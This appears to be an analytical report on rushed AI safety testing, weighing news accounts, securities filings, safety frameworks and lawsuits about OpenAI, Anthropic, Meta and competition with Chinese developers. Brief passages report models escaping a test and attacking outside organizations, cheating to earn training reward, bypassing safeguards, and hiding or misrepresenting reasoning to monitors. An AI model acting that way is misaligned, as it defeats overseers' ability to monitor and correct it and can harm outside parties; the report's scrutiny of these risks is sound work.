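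Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Criddle it had become less thorough. OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models, down from several months. Some o3 testers had less than a week. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which launched in 2023, and one said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

That detail is the article's best argument for longer testing, because a tester with less than a week could not make a discovery that takes two months. It may overstate the problem, though, since GPT-4's testers were working out what to look for, and later testers could start from what they had learned.

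OpenAI had promised to build customized versions of its models to see how far someone could push them toward misuse, such as making a virus spread more easily. Engineers do this by fine-tuning, or training the model further on specialized data, in this case from virology. According to Goldbach's copy of the article, OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model, and only in a limited way. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the promise but said that if OpenAI was not keeping it, "the public deserves to know."

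OpenAI ran some safety tests on checkpoints, which are versions saved before training ends, and then kept improving the model. One former technical employee said it was bad practice for OpenAI to release a different model from the one it had evaluated. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched.

OpenAI replied mainly that its testing had become more efficient, partly through automation, and so took less time. It also said there was no agreed recipe for work such as fine-tuning, and that it had tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between moving fast and being careful. Automation probably explains part of the reduction, since a computer can repeat a fixed set of questions overnight. It helps less with the open-ended searching that revealed GPT-4's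 abilities after two months.

METR, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, supported the testers' account under its own name. It said it had "relatively little time" with o3, and less than with o1, an earlier reasoning model, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. METR was well placed to know how long it had, so its statement supports the claim that testing time was shortened, but it doesn't establish why.

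#### What the sources said about the cause

In the Financial Times, "people familiar with the matter" say that "competitive pressures" drove the shortage of time. Criddle adds in the same sentence that OpenAI is racing large technology companies such as Meta and Google, and start-ups such as xAI, to "cash in" on the technology. She attributes only the first claim to the sources, and the only words she quotes from them are "competitive pressures."

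The sources may well have named Meta, Google and xAI themselves, with Criddle then shortening what they said, or Criddle may equally have added the names as background.

One person who was testing o3 gave a slightly different reason for the hurry. The tester said testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less, "but because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." The tester called the hurry "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster." Customer demand is closely related to competition for customers, but a company with no close rival could also rush to meet demand.

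Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said AI companies were under pressure "to race each other." He was describing the industry, not the preparations for o3.

Nobody in the article said why o3 had to come out that week, or whether OpenAI skipped the fine-tuning because of the deadline or the expense. People familiar with such tests said the tests required outside experts, special data sets, engineers and computing power, so a company might cut them even with months to spare.

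### How other outlets changed the rival

Other outlets retold the Financial Times story within days but disagreed about whom OpenAI was racing. Depending on which version they saw, readers would take o3 as evidence of competition either among American companies or with China.

City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* named Google, Meta and xAI in the outlet's own voice, as Criddle had. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* named the same companies but wrote that "sources say" OpenAI wanted to keep pace with them. That wording attributes the names to the insiders, which Criddle's original sentence did not do.

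On the same day as the Financial Times report, Investing.com wrote in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) that OpenAI was trying to keep its edge "especially amid heightened competition from new Chinese entrants such as DeepSeek." It did not attribute this to the newspaper or the eight sources, and a careful reader could tell that it was background.

Just after quoting a tester, TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) wrote that the rush "is attributed to" OpenAI's wish to stay ahead, especially as open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek gained ground. It did not say who attributed the rush to this, so most readers would mistakenly assume the testers did.

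Goldbach's transcription doesn't mention DeepSeek or any other Chinese company. The original therefore supports the version with American rivals, on the reporter's authority, but not the version with DeepSeek. The sources' own statements are compatible with both. Another outlet's mention of DeepSeek was a reasonable guess, since Altman had said in January 2025 that OpenAI would bring some releases forward in response to DeepSeek's new model, but it was not an insider's explanation of o3.

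All four retellings depend on the same eight people, so they also can't be counted as independent reports. Some of them quote unreliably. City AM quoted a tester as saying that this was the time to be "more cautious, not less," but that remark is missing from Goldbach's copy. It also reworded what Kokotajlo had said and kept the quotation marks.

### Other launches with a stated cause

#### o1 and OpenAI's investors

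OpenAI unveiled o1 on September 12, 2024, in a preview version and a smaller version for mathematics and coding. A source told Kahn and colleagues that some employees thought the model was too inconsistent and not safe enough to release. Many of the teams under Murati objected to the launch, but management overruled them. The team that normally makes a model safer and more useful before its debut was still working on o1 weeks after the launch.

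The source said Altman had pushed for a fast release largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead of its competitors. The company was then trying to raise up to $7 billion in a deal that would value it at $150 billion.

This explanation is more specific than the one for o3, although it seems to rest on a single person. On this account, Altman wanted investors to see that OpenAI's models were better than its competitors', and was not answering a particular launch by another company. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, replied that the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations" and that the company had delivered o1 safely. The article gives no figure for how long the safety tests took, so o1 is better described as a disputed launch than as a measured case of compressed testing.

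#### GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3

In late 2025, after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Altman declared a "code red" and ordered OpenAI to concentrate staff and computing power on improving ChatGPT. ChatGPT's traffic had been slowing and the company feared losing customers to Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*.

Sources familiar with OpenAI's plans told The Verge that the company had meant to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the release forward because of pressure from competitors. The passage, carried in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, gives December 9 as the new target. OpenAI launched the model on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

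Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular." Selected customers had been trying the model for several weeks. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, pointed out that this would mean OpenAI had finished the model before Altman declared the code red.

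Both accounts could be true, because a company can finish a model in November and still decide to launch it two weeks early. But the sources discussed only the release date, not safety tests, and Simo said OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. GPT-5.2 is therefore good evidence that a domestic rival can lead a company to change a launch date, but the change alone isn't evidence that testers lost time.

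#### Warnings about security during testing in 2026

Months before OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked outside organizations, two employees emailed warnings to top executives, according to a New York Times investigation published by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's copy of the investigation, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

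According to the newspaper, the executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. This reason came from the executives themselves, whereas in the accounts of GPT-4o and o3, people outside senior management explained the hurry.

This case differs from the usual compressed testing because the employees were asking for better security around the tests. But the schedule seems to have had the same effect, leaving less time to fix a problem staff had already pointed out. The table below omits this case because it concerns several models.

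#### Accounts without a particular launch

In November 2026, Axios drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The employees feared models that the companies had not released, so there was no launch date or testing period to explain. The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the article, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), describes company leaders as focused on growth, investment and the race with China, but as with o3, a summary is poor evidence of who said what.

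In 2025 and 2026, few accounts gave a reason for a specific launch at Google, Meta, xAI or Anthropic. Testers at those companies may have had more time, or may have talked to reporters less. The many safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 were also freer to criticize it than people who still worked there. The table therefore shows a pattern only at OpenAI, and it would be risky to assume the other companies' launches had the same causes.

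The table gives the cause as the insiders stated it and omits names that only a reporter supplied. It includes Google for GPT-4o because Fortune's sources described Google's plans, though the reporters wrote the sentence about OpenAI's motive. OpenAI disputed the accounts of the cause for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

| Launch | Source | Time allowed for safety testing | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Washington Post, in the Sun Journal | One week | A launch date set by OpenAI's leaders |
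| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Kahn and colleagues | Nine days | A launch date set to upstage Google's conference |
| o1, September 2024 | Kahn and colleagues | No figure | Altman's wish to impress investors |
| o3, April 2025 | Financial Times, in Goldbach | Less than a week for some testers | "Competitive pressures"; one tester said demand |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | The Verge, in Briefly | No figure | Pressure from competitors, which moved the release date |

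## Accounts that name Chinese competitors

None of the insiders who explained the rushed OpenAI launches of 2024 and 2025 named a Chinese company. But Chinese competitors do come up outside policy settings, so the pattern of citing China in public and blaming American rivals in private has exceptions. The main ones are Sam Altman's post about a Chinese model in January 2025, Meta's reaction to the same model, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 and an Axios investigation that November. None of the four describes safety testers losing time. Only the Meta case concerns a particular launch, that of Llama 4, and the reporting on it deals with the model's quality.

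### Altman's promise to "pull up some releases"

DeepSeek, a startup backed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek said R1 could match models such as ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost. On January 27, Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price." He promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models, called it "legit invigorating to have a new competitor," and added, "we will pull up some releases."

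"Pull up" here means to bring a release forward, and Silicon UK's *OpenAI's Altman Promises 'Much Better' Models After DeepSeek Reveal* described the plan that way at the time. Altman therefore volunteered, outside any hearing, that a Chinese product would change OpenAI's launch dates. The people who explained the reasons for the GPT-4o and o3 deadlines all did so anonymously.

Altman did not name the releases. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* suggested that he meant o3, which OpenAI had unveiled but not yet launched. The first model OpenAI released after the post was o3-mini, a smaller version, on January 31. He is unlikely to have meant that one, because he had announced on January 17, before R1 appeared, that outside safety researchers had tested it and that it would ship in about two weeks. The full o3 also seems unlikely, because Altman said in February that OpenAI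 would no longer release it as a separate model and changed his mind only in April, shortly before the launch.

There seems to be no public account of which launches OpenAI moved, or of testers losing time as a result. The outlets that named DeepSeek when they retold the o3 story added the name themselves. A company can also bring forward the release of a model whose tests are already complete, and OpenAI implied roughly this in its account of GPT-5.2.

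Altman may have been reassuring customers and investors as much as announcing a plan, since R1 had just shaken the stock market. The Hill noted that he seemed less worried than others in and around the industry. OpenAI was investigating whether DeepSeek had "improperly distilled" its models, meaning trained its own model on their outputs. "People will distill our models," Altman said. "Whatever, that's fine." Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) reported that by the end of the week he was also saying OpenAI needed a new open-source strategy. That would be a way to respond to DeepSeek without changing any launch date.

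### Meta's war rooms and Llama 4

Meta had more reason than OpenAI to worry about DeepSeek, because Meta and DeepSeek both gave away the weights of their models. Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, reportedly warned coworkers that the next Llama might not be as good as DeepSeek's latest model. Meta set up four "war rooms" of engineers in response, according to a report by The Information summarized in *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

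Two of the teams were to work out how High-Flyer had made DeepSeek's model so cheap to train and run, so that Meta could do the same with Llama. A third would try to find out what data DeepSeek had used, and the fourth would consider redesigning Llama to resemble DeepSeek's model. The Information's sources were anonymous employees. Meta replied that it had regularly evaluated all competing models since forming its generative AI group.

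None of the four teams was assigned to launch Llama 4 sooner, and their work probably delayed the launch, since redesigning a model takes time. The Decoder's *Meta reportedly prepares to launch Llama 4 after delays and internal overhaul* describes one such redesign. Meta's staff had argued for more than a year about adopting a "mixture of experts" design, which saves computing power by activating only the parts of a model that a task needs. DeepSeek's success with the design was reportedly a turning point.

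Meta then delayed Llama 4 repeatedly. According to MT Newswires' *Meta Platforms Plans to Debut Llama 4 AI Model in April* (2025), people close to the matter said this was because the model had done worse than expected on technical benchmarks and because Meta feared it would lag behind some features of OpenAI's models. So DeepSeek influenced the design, but concern about OpenAI, a domestic rival, helped to delay the launch. Fear of falling behind can make a company hurry, but it can also lead managers to hold a model back until it compares well.

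Meta released two versions of Llama 4, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday, April 5, 2025. Asked about the unusual weekend release, Zuckerberg said only that the model was ready then, according to Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release*. The Information soon wrote that it was "beginning to look like Meta may have rushed the release."

The complaints that followed were about performance. Meta had submitted an experimental version of Maverick to LMArena, which ranks models, that differed from the one the public could download. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

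This is evidence of a company anxious to look good beside its competitors. It doesn't establish whether Meta shortened its checks for dangerous abilities.

Meta also delayed its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, even though DeepSeek had given it a strong reason to show off its best model quickly. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, reports that engineers were struggling to improve the model enough and that its expected release slipped to June and then to "fall or later."

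### Chinese companies as rivals for customers

Altman called DeepSeek a "new competitor" and praised its price. Meta's engineers wanted to know how it had cut its costs. Commercial competition could explain both reactions without any concern about the Chinese government, because a startup in Paris or Seattle with the same model at the same price would have put the same pressure on both companies.

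Competition with a Chinese company can be purely commercial. A manager at an American developer who brings a launch forward because of DeepSeek may fear only the loss of customers and revenue, whereas claims about an AI race with China usually concern the Chinese government gaining military or economic power over the United States.

American companies' use of Chinese models in 2026 is a good example of ordinary commercial competition. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November that startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customize and effective. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. A company that picks a cheaper model is trying to save money, and an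 American developer may lose a sale as a result.

The committee chairs nevertheless considered the trend a security risk and recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

American developers have an interest in encouraging the second view. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reports that both companies were warning policymakers about open-weight models in July 2026. Both sell access to closed models, so limits on open ones would hurt their competitors. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the big American companies are warning of risks while cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge. The warnings could still be correct, but limits would also have drawbacks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios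 that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research," because scientists can study and modify open models more freely.

Anthropic's complaints about distillation mix the two kinds of rivalry in a similar way. It has accused Chinese developers of training their cheaper models on Claude's outputs through "industrial-scale distillation campaigns," according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). If competitors copy its product and charge less, Anthropic is harmed commercially, whether or not the copying also helps the Chinese state. Critics reply that distillation is a standard part of AI development, and that Anthropic is poorly placed to complain because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

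Some people reject the distinction because they think commercial success decides the contest between countries. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, said in September 2025 that he measures American success by market share, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Brad Smith of Microsoft had told senators much the same in May. On their view, DoorDash's choice of a Chinese model is a small loss for the United States as well as a lost sale. Dario Amodei, speaking at the same event as Krishnan, put more weight on computing power and said that chips might be the only advantage the United States still had over China. On his view, the country could lose some customers to Chinese models and still keep its more important lead in computing power.

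Reporters can also blur the distinction. When the Daily Caller News Foundation covered Altman's Senate testimony in May 2025, it placed his January post about DeepSeek just after a paragraph on America's fragile lead over China, though the post mentioned neither country.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Over the previous three years, he had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

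Coxon did not mention China or any Chinese company in his seven posts. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that he had said OpenAI and Anthropic were more focused on beating each other and "global competitors" than on safety. The phrase "global competitors" is Huamani's paraphrase. Most readers would take it to mean Chinese companies, especially since the article ends by saying that both companies want to outpace Chinese developers, a remark that is also Huamani's own.

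He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He said people at Anthropic did, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly. "No one else" could include DeepSeek as easily as OpenAI or Google.

Coxon used the word "global" only once. He thought accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made "pacing agreements between U.S. labs more viable," but he doubted that anyone was on track to prevent "a global race." Preventing one might require costly steps, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Huamani's paraphrase is therefore understandable, but it presents Coxon's fear of a worldwide race as a claim that such a race already motivated the companies.

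Coxon's account of Anthropic also suggests that people who think their competitors are reckless may hurry so that the most careful company arrives first, even if they care little about sales or American power. Others in the industry described a similar pressure that week. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly felt unable to slow down safely on their own and wanted governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd to anyone who took the stakes seriously.

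Coxon is a credible witness to how his colleagues talked about the race, but he worked on training models and did not describe how either company tested a model before launch.

### The Axios investigation of November 2026

Mills reported in Axios on OpenAI and Anthropic insiders who had fears about unreleased models. The insiders disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

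The sources gave technical reasons for their fears. Training rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. More testing time might uncover some of this behavior, but would help less if the model had learned to hide it.

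Researchers and employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Mills does not mention China when describing these fears.

In The New Voice of Ukraine's retelling, executives and President Trump bring up competition with China. It reports that Altman, Amodei and other executives stress that China could overtake American companies if the United States declined to build extremely powerful AI. Trump had called proposals for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the country against China. The retelling also reworded the employees' complaint. Mills wrote of profits, but The New Voice of Ukraine wrote that staff accused management of putting "the drive to win the tech race" above safety. Anyone who read only the retelling could easily conclude that the employees were blaming the race with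 China.

Both companies told Mills they were prepared to accept delays. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us," and that it had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to do more work on security.

The employees' fear about profits doesn't show which competitors the executives have in mind, because OpenAI can lose revenue to Anthropic or to a Chinese developer with a cheaper model.

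## What filings, safety frameworks and court records say about rivals

The executives and insiders quoted so far risked little by being vague about competitors. A company takes a bigger risk when it describes its business to investors, because they can sue over a false statement. It also has to be careful in its safety framework, which California law now requires large developers to follow. People who sue AI companies must eventually support their claims with evidence. Companies and plaintiffs are not neutral, but their reasons for slanting their accounts differ from those of a witness at a hearing or an employee talking to a reporter.

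### Securities filings

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks selling the shares if the document contains an important falsehood or misleads by omission. The commission doesn't vouch for the contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

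The threat of lawsuits discourages companies from lying in their filings but encourages them to list many risks, since investors will struggle to sue over a risk the company disclosed in advance. Anthropic's S-1 covers threats to its business in about 94 of its roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Most companies going public warn that competition could hurt them, so such a warning is weak evidence that a competitor has already made the company hurry.

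#### Anthropic's filing of October 2026

Anthropic told investors that its own models could make its safety work worse. Its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research," it wrote, so a model that pursued the wrong goals could undermine that research. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, sometimes by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result."

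The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. On this reading, Anthropic claims that without it, the company will lose to its rivals.

Together, the two passages suggest how competition could weaken safety even if no one shortens a test. Fear of rivals gives Anthropic a reason to hand more research to its models, and the more research they do, the more damage a misaligned one could cause. But this is an inference from separate parts of the filing, and it concerns how the company develops AI over several years, so it can't explain why testers got one week instead of four before a particular launch.

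Anthropic also has a financial reason to hurry. According to Mowshowitz, it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power and has $131 billion on hand. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, $800 billion is about 12 years of revenue, so Anthropic needs to keep growing quickly even if it can spread the payments over many years. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had "struggled" that quarter relative to OpenAI and others, partly because of the quality of OpenAI's Astra model.

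Anthropic also has some legal protection if it delays a dangerous model. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Directors could cite that duty to defend the delay.

But Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would slow down by itself. Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, but it wants other measures to slow frontier development to apply across the industry. That could mean an agreement among American companies or one that includes DeepSeek and Alibaba, which would be much harder to reach.

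Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, because the company wants to look as normal as possible to investors. If so, the company has the opposite incentive from an executive at a Senate hearing, who gains from making the stakes sound enormous.

The filing contains warnings similar to Amodei's about China. Anthropic wrote that authoritarian governments could use AI to create surveillance states, and said it was committed to working with free societies to counteract this. It added that AI could concentrate power "both within and between countries." These warnings are about what governments may do with AI, so they don't show which company Anthropic has in mind when it sets a launch date.

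In a filing for investors, Anthropic described the US government as a business risk, whereas people who describe a race with China usually treat American companies and their government as being on the same side. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a national security risk, and Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court when it filed. It warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or decide against them.

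#### SpaceX's filing for xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI, a frontier AI developer, on February 2, 2026. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, SpaceX wrote that it knew of no misstatements about its market position, but that such information comes partly from management's "estimates and beliefs" and is "inherently uncertain and imprecise." A company's ranking of itself against its competitors is therefore partly management's opinion, even in a document that investors can sue over.

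SpaceX named the outside reports behind its market data, and most of the ones about AI cover data centers, chips and electricity. One is titled *The 175 GW Crisis: America's Power Grid Cannot Keep Up with AI Data Centers*. OpenAI had raised the same power shortage with the White House in October 2025.

### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

SB 53 binds large developers to their frameworks, so a company has good reason to state accurately what it will do, but also a reason to keep its commitments flexible. If its framework lets it relax its rules because of a competitor, it can do so without violating the framework.

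A competitor clause also shows that management expects competition to put pressure on its safety rules, since companies don't usually write exceptions for situations they consider impossible.

#### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, one day before it launched o3 and four days after the Financial Times reported that o3's testers had been short of time. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards." Fortune (2025) reported that this statement had drawn criticism.

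OpenAI set four conditions for the adjustment. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks in the world had changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that a safeguard on one model prevents less harm if criminals can get the same help from another. If a competitor releases a model that will explain how to make a biological weapon, someone whom ChatGPT refuses can use that model instead. Critics can reply that a second dangerous model may still add to the harm, because it reaches more people or makes fewer mistakes. OpenAI would also be judging the size of that added harm while losing customers to the less restricted product.

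This clause would not have justified rushing GPT-4o. Google was about to show new features at its conference, but nobody has suggested that they were dangerous and lacked safeguards. A competitor's launch date or better product does not meet OpenAI's conditions. The conditions also concern the protections OpenAI puts on a model, while the testers complained about how few days they had to examine one.

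"Another frontier AI developer" could be Google or DeepSeek. But a Chinese company may be more likely to trigger the clause by releasing an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads one can train its safeguards away. OpenAI's main domestic rivals are ahead of the Chinese developers and will probably reach a dangerous ability first. The clause would come into play months later, when an open-weight model caught up.

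The same version of the framework relied more heavily on automated evaluations, partly to speed up product development. This supports what OpenAI had told the Financial Times about why its testing took less time.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks when it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. On August 18, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It is unclear whether the new version will keep the competitor clause.

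No competitor's release prompted the rewrite. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards, both concerning its own models: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra, a model it delayed, might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A clause that lets a company copy a careless competitor is also little help to the first company to reach a dangerous capability, because no competitor has yet released a model with it.

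#### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. According to Semafor, the older versions committed Anthropic to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24.

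Competition was an explicit part of Anthropic's reasoning for its new policy. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others kept training and releasing models without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that "unilateral commitments" no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

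Anthropic said under its own name that competition had led it to weaken a safety promise. The insiders who described safety testing of GPT-4o and o3 were mostly anonymous, and OpenAI disputed what they said. Anthropic had nothing to gain from inventing this reason, though it may have preferred it to a less flattering one, such as the cost of keeping the promise.

The argument depends on whether a pause by Anthropic would leave the world less safe. It would if customers and researchers moved to careless companies and Anthropic could not study dangerous models without building them, but not if the pause persuaded governments or other companies to slow down too. Anthropic is also a poor judge of the question, since its answer allows it to keep selling its newest models.

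Anthropic wrote of "others" and "developers" without separating American companies from Chinese ones. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulatory input. American regulators have little power over Chinese developers, so this suggests that domestic rivals are a large part of the problem. The evidence is not conclusive, because a treaty would also count as regulation.

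Version 3.0 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, both have an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors." Time reported in February that the new policy promised to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if Anthropic's leaders thought that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company that is slightly behind, or believes it is, would not have to delay development under the second promise.

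*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, raises the concern that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But it concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping promises that a company won't follow in practice. It also welcomes the new public risk reports, though it notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

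Taken literally, OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises should stop them from causing each other to lower their safeguards. OpenAI would have to stay more protective than a careless competitor, and Anthropic would have to do at least as well as its competitors. But a third company with hardly any safeguards, whether American or Chinese, could still lead OpenAI to lower its own.

### Lawsuits over GPT-4o

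A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, contains only one side's allegations. The lawyers who sign it certify that they have evidence or expect to find some, and a judge can penalize them for making things up. But plaintiffs want to make the defendant look as bad as possible, and they generally cannot be sued for defamation over what they write in a complaint. Testimony deserves more weight because lying under oath is perjury. Emails and memos from before the dispute are often better still, because the people who wrote them did not know they would be evidence.

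#### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that Altman moved up GPT-4o's deadline to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible," according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, Altman allegedly moved the launch to May 13, 2024, one day before Google launched a competing version of its Gemini model.

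The parents' allegation matches what Fortune's sources had said the previous autumn about Google's conference, but the parents also hold Altman personally responsible. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that he overruled safety staff who demanded more time for red-teaming. In Fortune's account, the safety teams pleaded with Murati, who told them the date could not change. Both accounts could be true if Altman had set the date and Murati was defending it.

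The parents also allege that OpenAI had originally scheduled the release for late 2024, according to Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege*. If so, the testers lost months because of Google's event. That would fit the preparedness representative's recollection that he realized only in April how little time there would be. An internal schedule from early 2024 could confirm or refute the allegation, and would be better evidence than the complaint or the press interviews.

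OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT. In 2024, it denied Fortune's account of how it chose the launch date.

Even if the allegation about Google is true, more time might not have prevented the harm. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the parents describe a chatbot that built a relationship with their son over many conversations and drew him away from people who could have supported him. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons. The parents also argue, based on what OpenAI published about the later GPT-5, that the company tested safety almost entirely with isolated prompts. Another month of such tests would probably not have revealed what happens over months of conversation, so OpenAI needed a different kind of test as well as a later launch.

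#### Two complaints from June 2026

Later plaintiffs repeated the allegation with less detail about the competitor. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman, "facing competition from other AI companies" and fearing that OpenAI was falling behind, overruled his safety team and compressed "months of safety testing into a single week." Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) uses nearly the same wording.

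These complaints add little independent evidence. Both quote the remark about the launch party that one of the Washington Post's anonymous sources made in 2024, so the Post's article and the two complaints all rely on the same person for that remark.

Both also get the order of events wrong. They describe a warning that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products," then a promise by Altman to do better, and then the rushed launch of GPT-4o, which makes the launch look like a broken promise. In fact, GPT-4o came out on May 13, 2024, Jan Leike published the warning on May 17, and Altman replied after that. The mistake doesn't disprove the claim about testing, but it shows that a complaint can misstate the order of events even when the dates are easy to check.

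#### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Altman, alleging that they had betrayed its original nonprofit mission. He also founded xAI, a domestic rival, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome. His claims were about OpenAI's structure and its founders' promises, so the case is only indirect evidence of how long testers had with any model.

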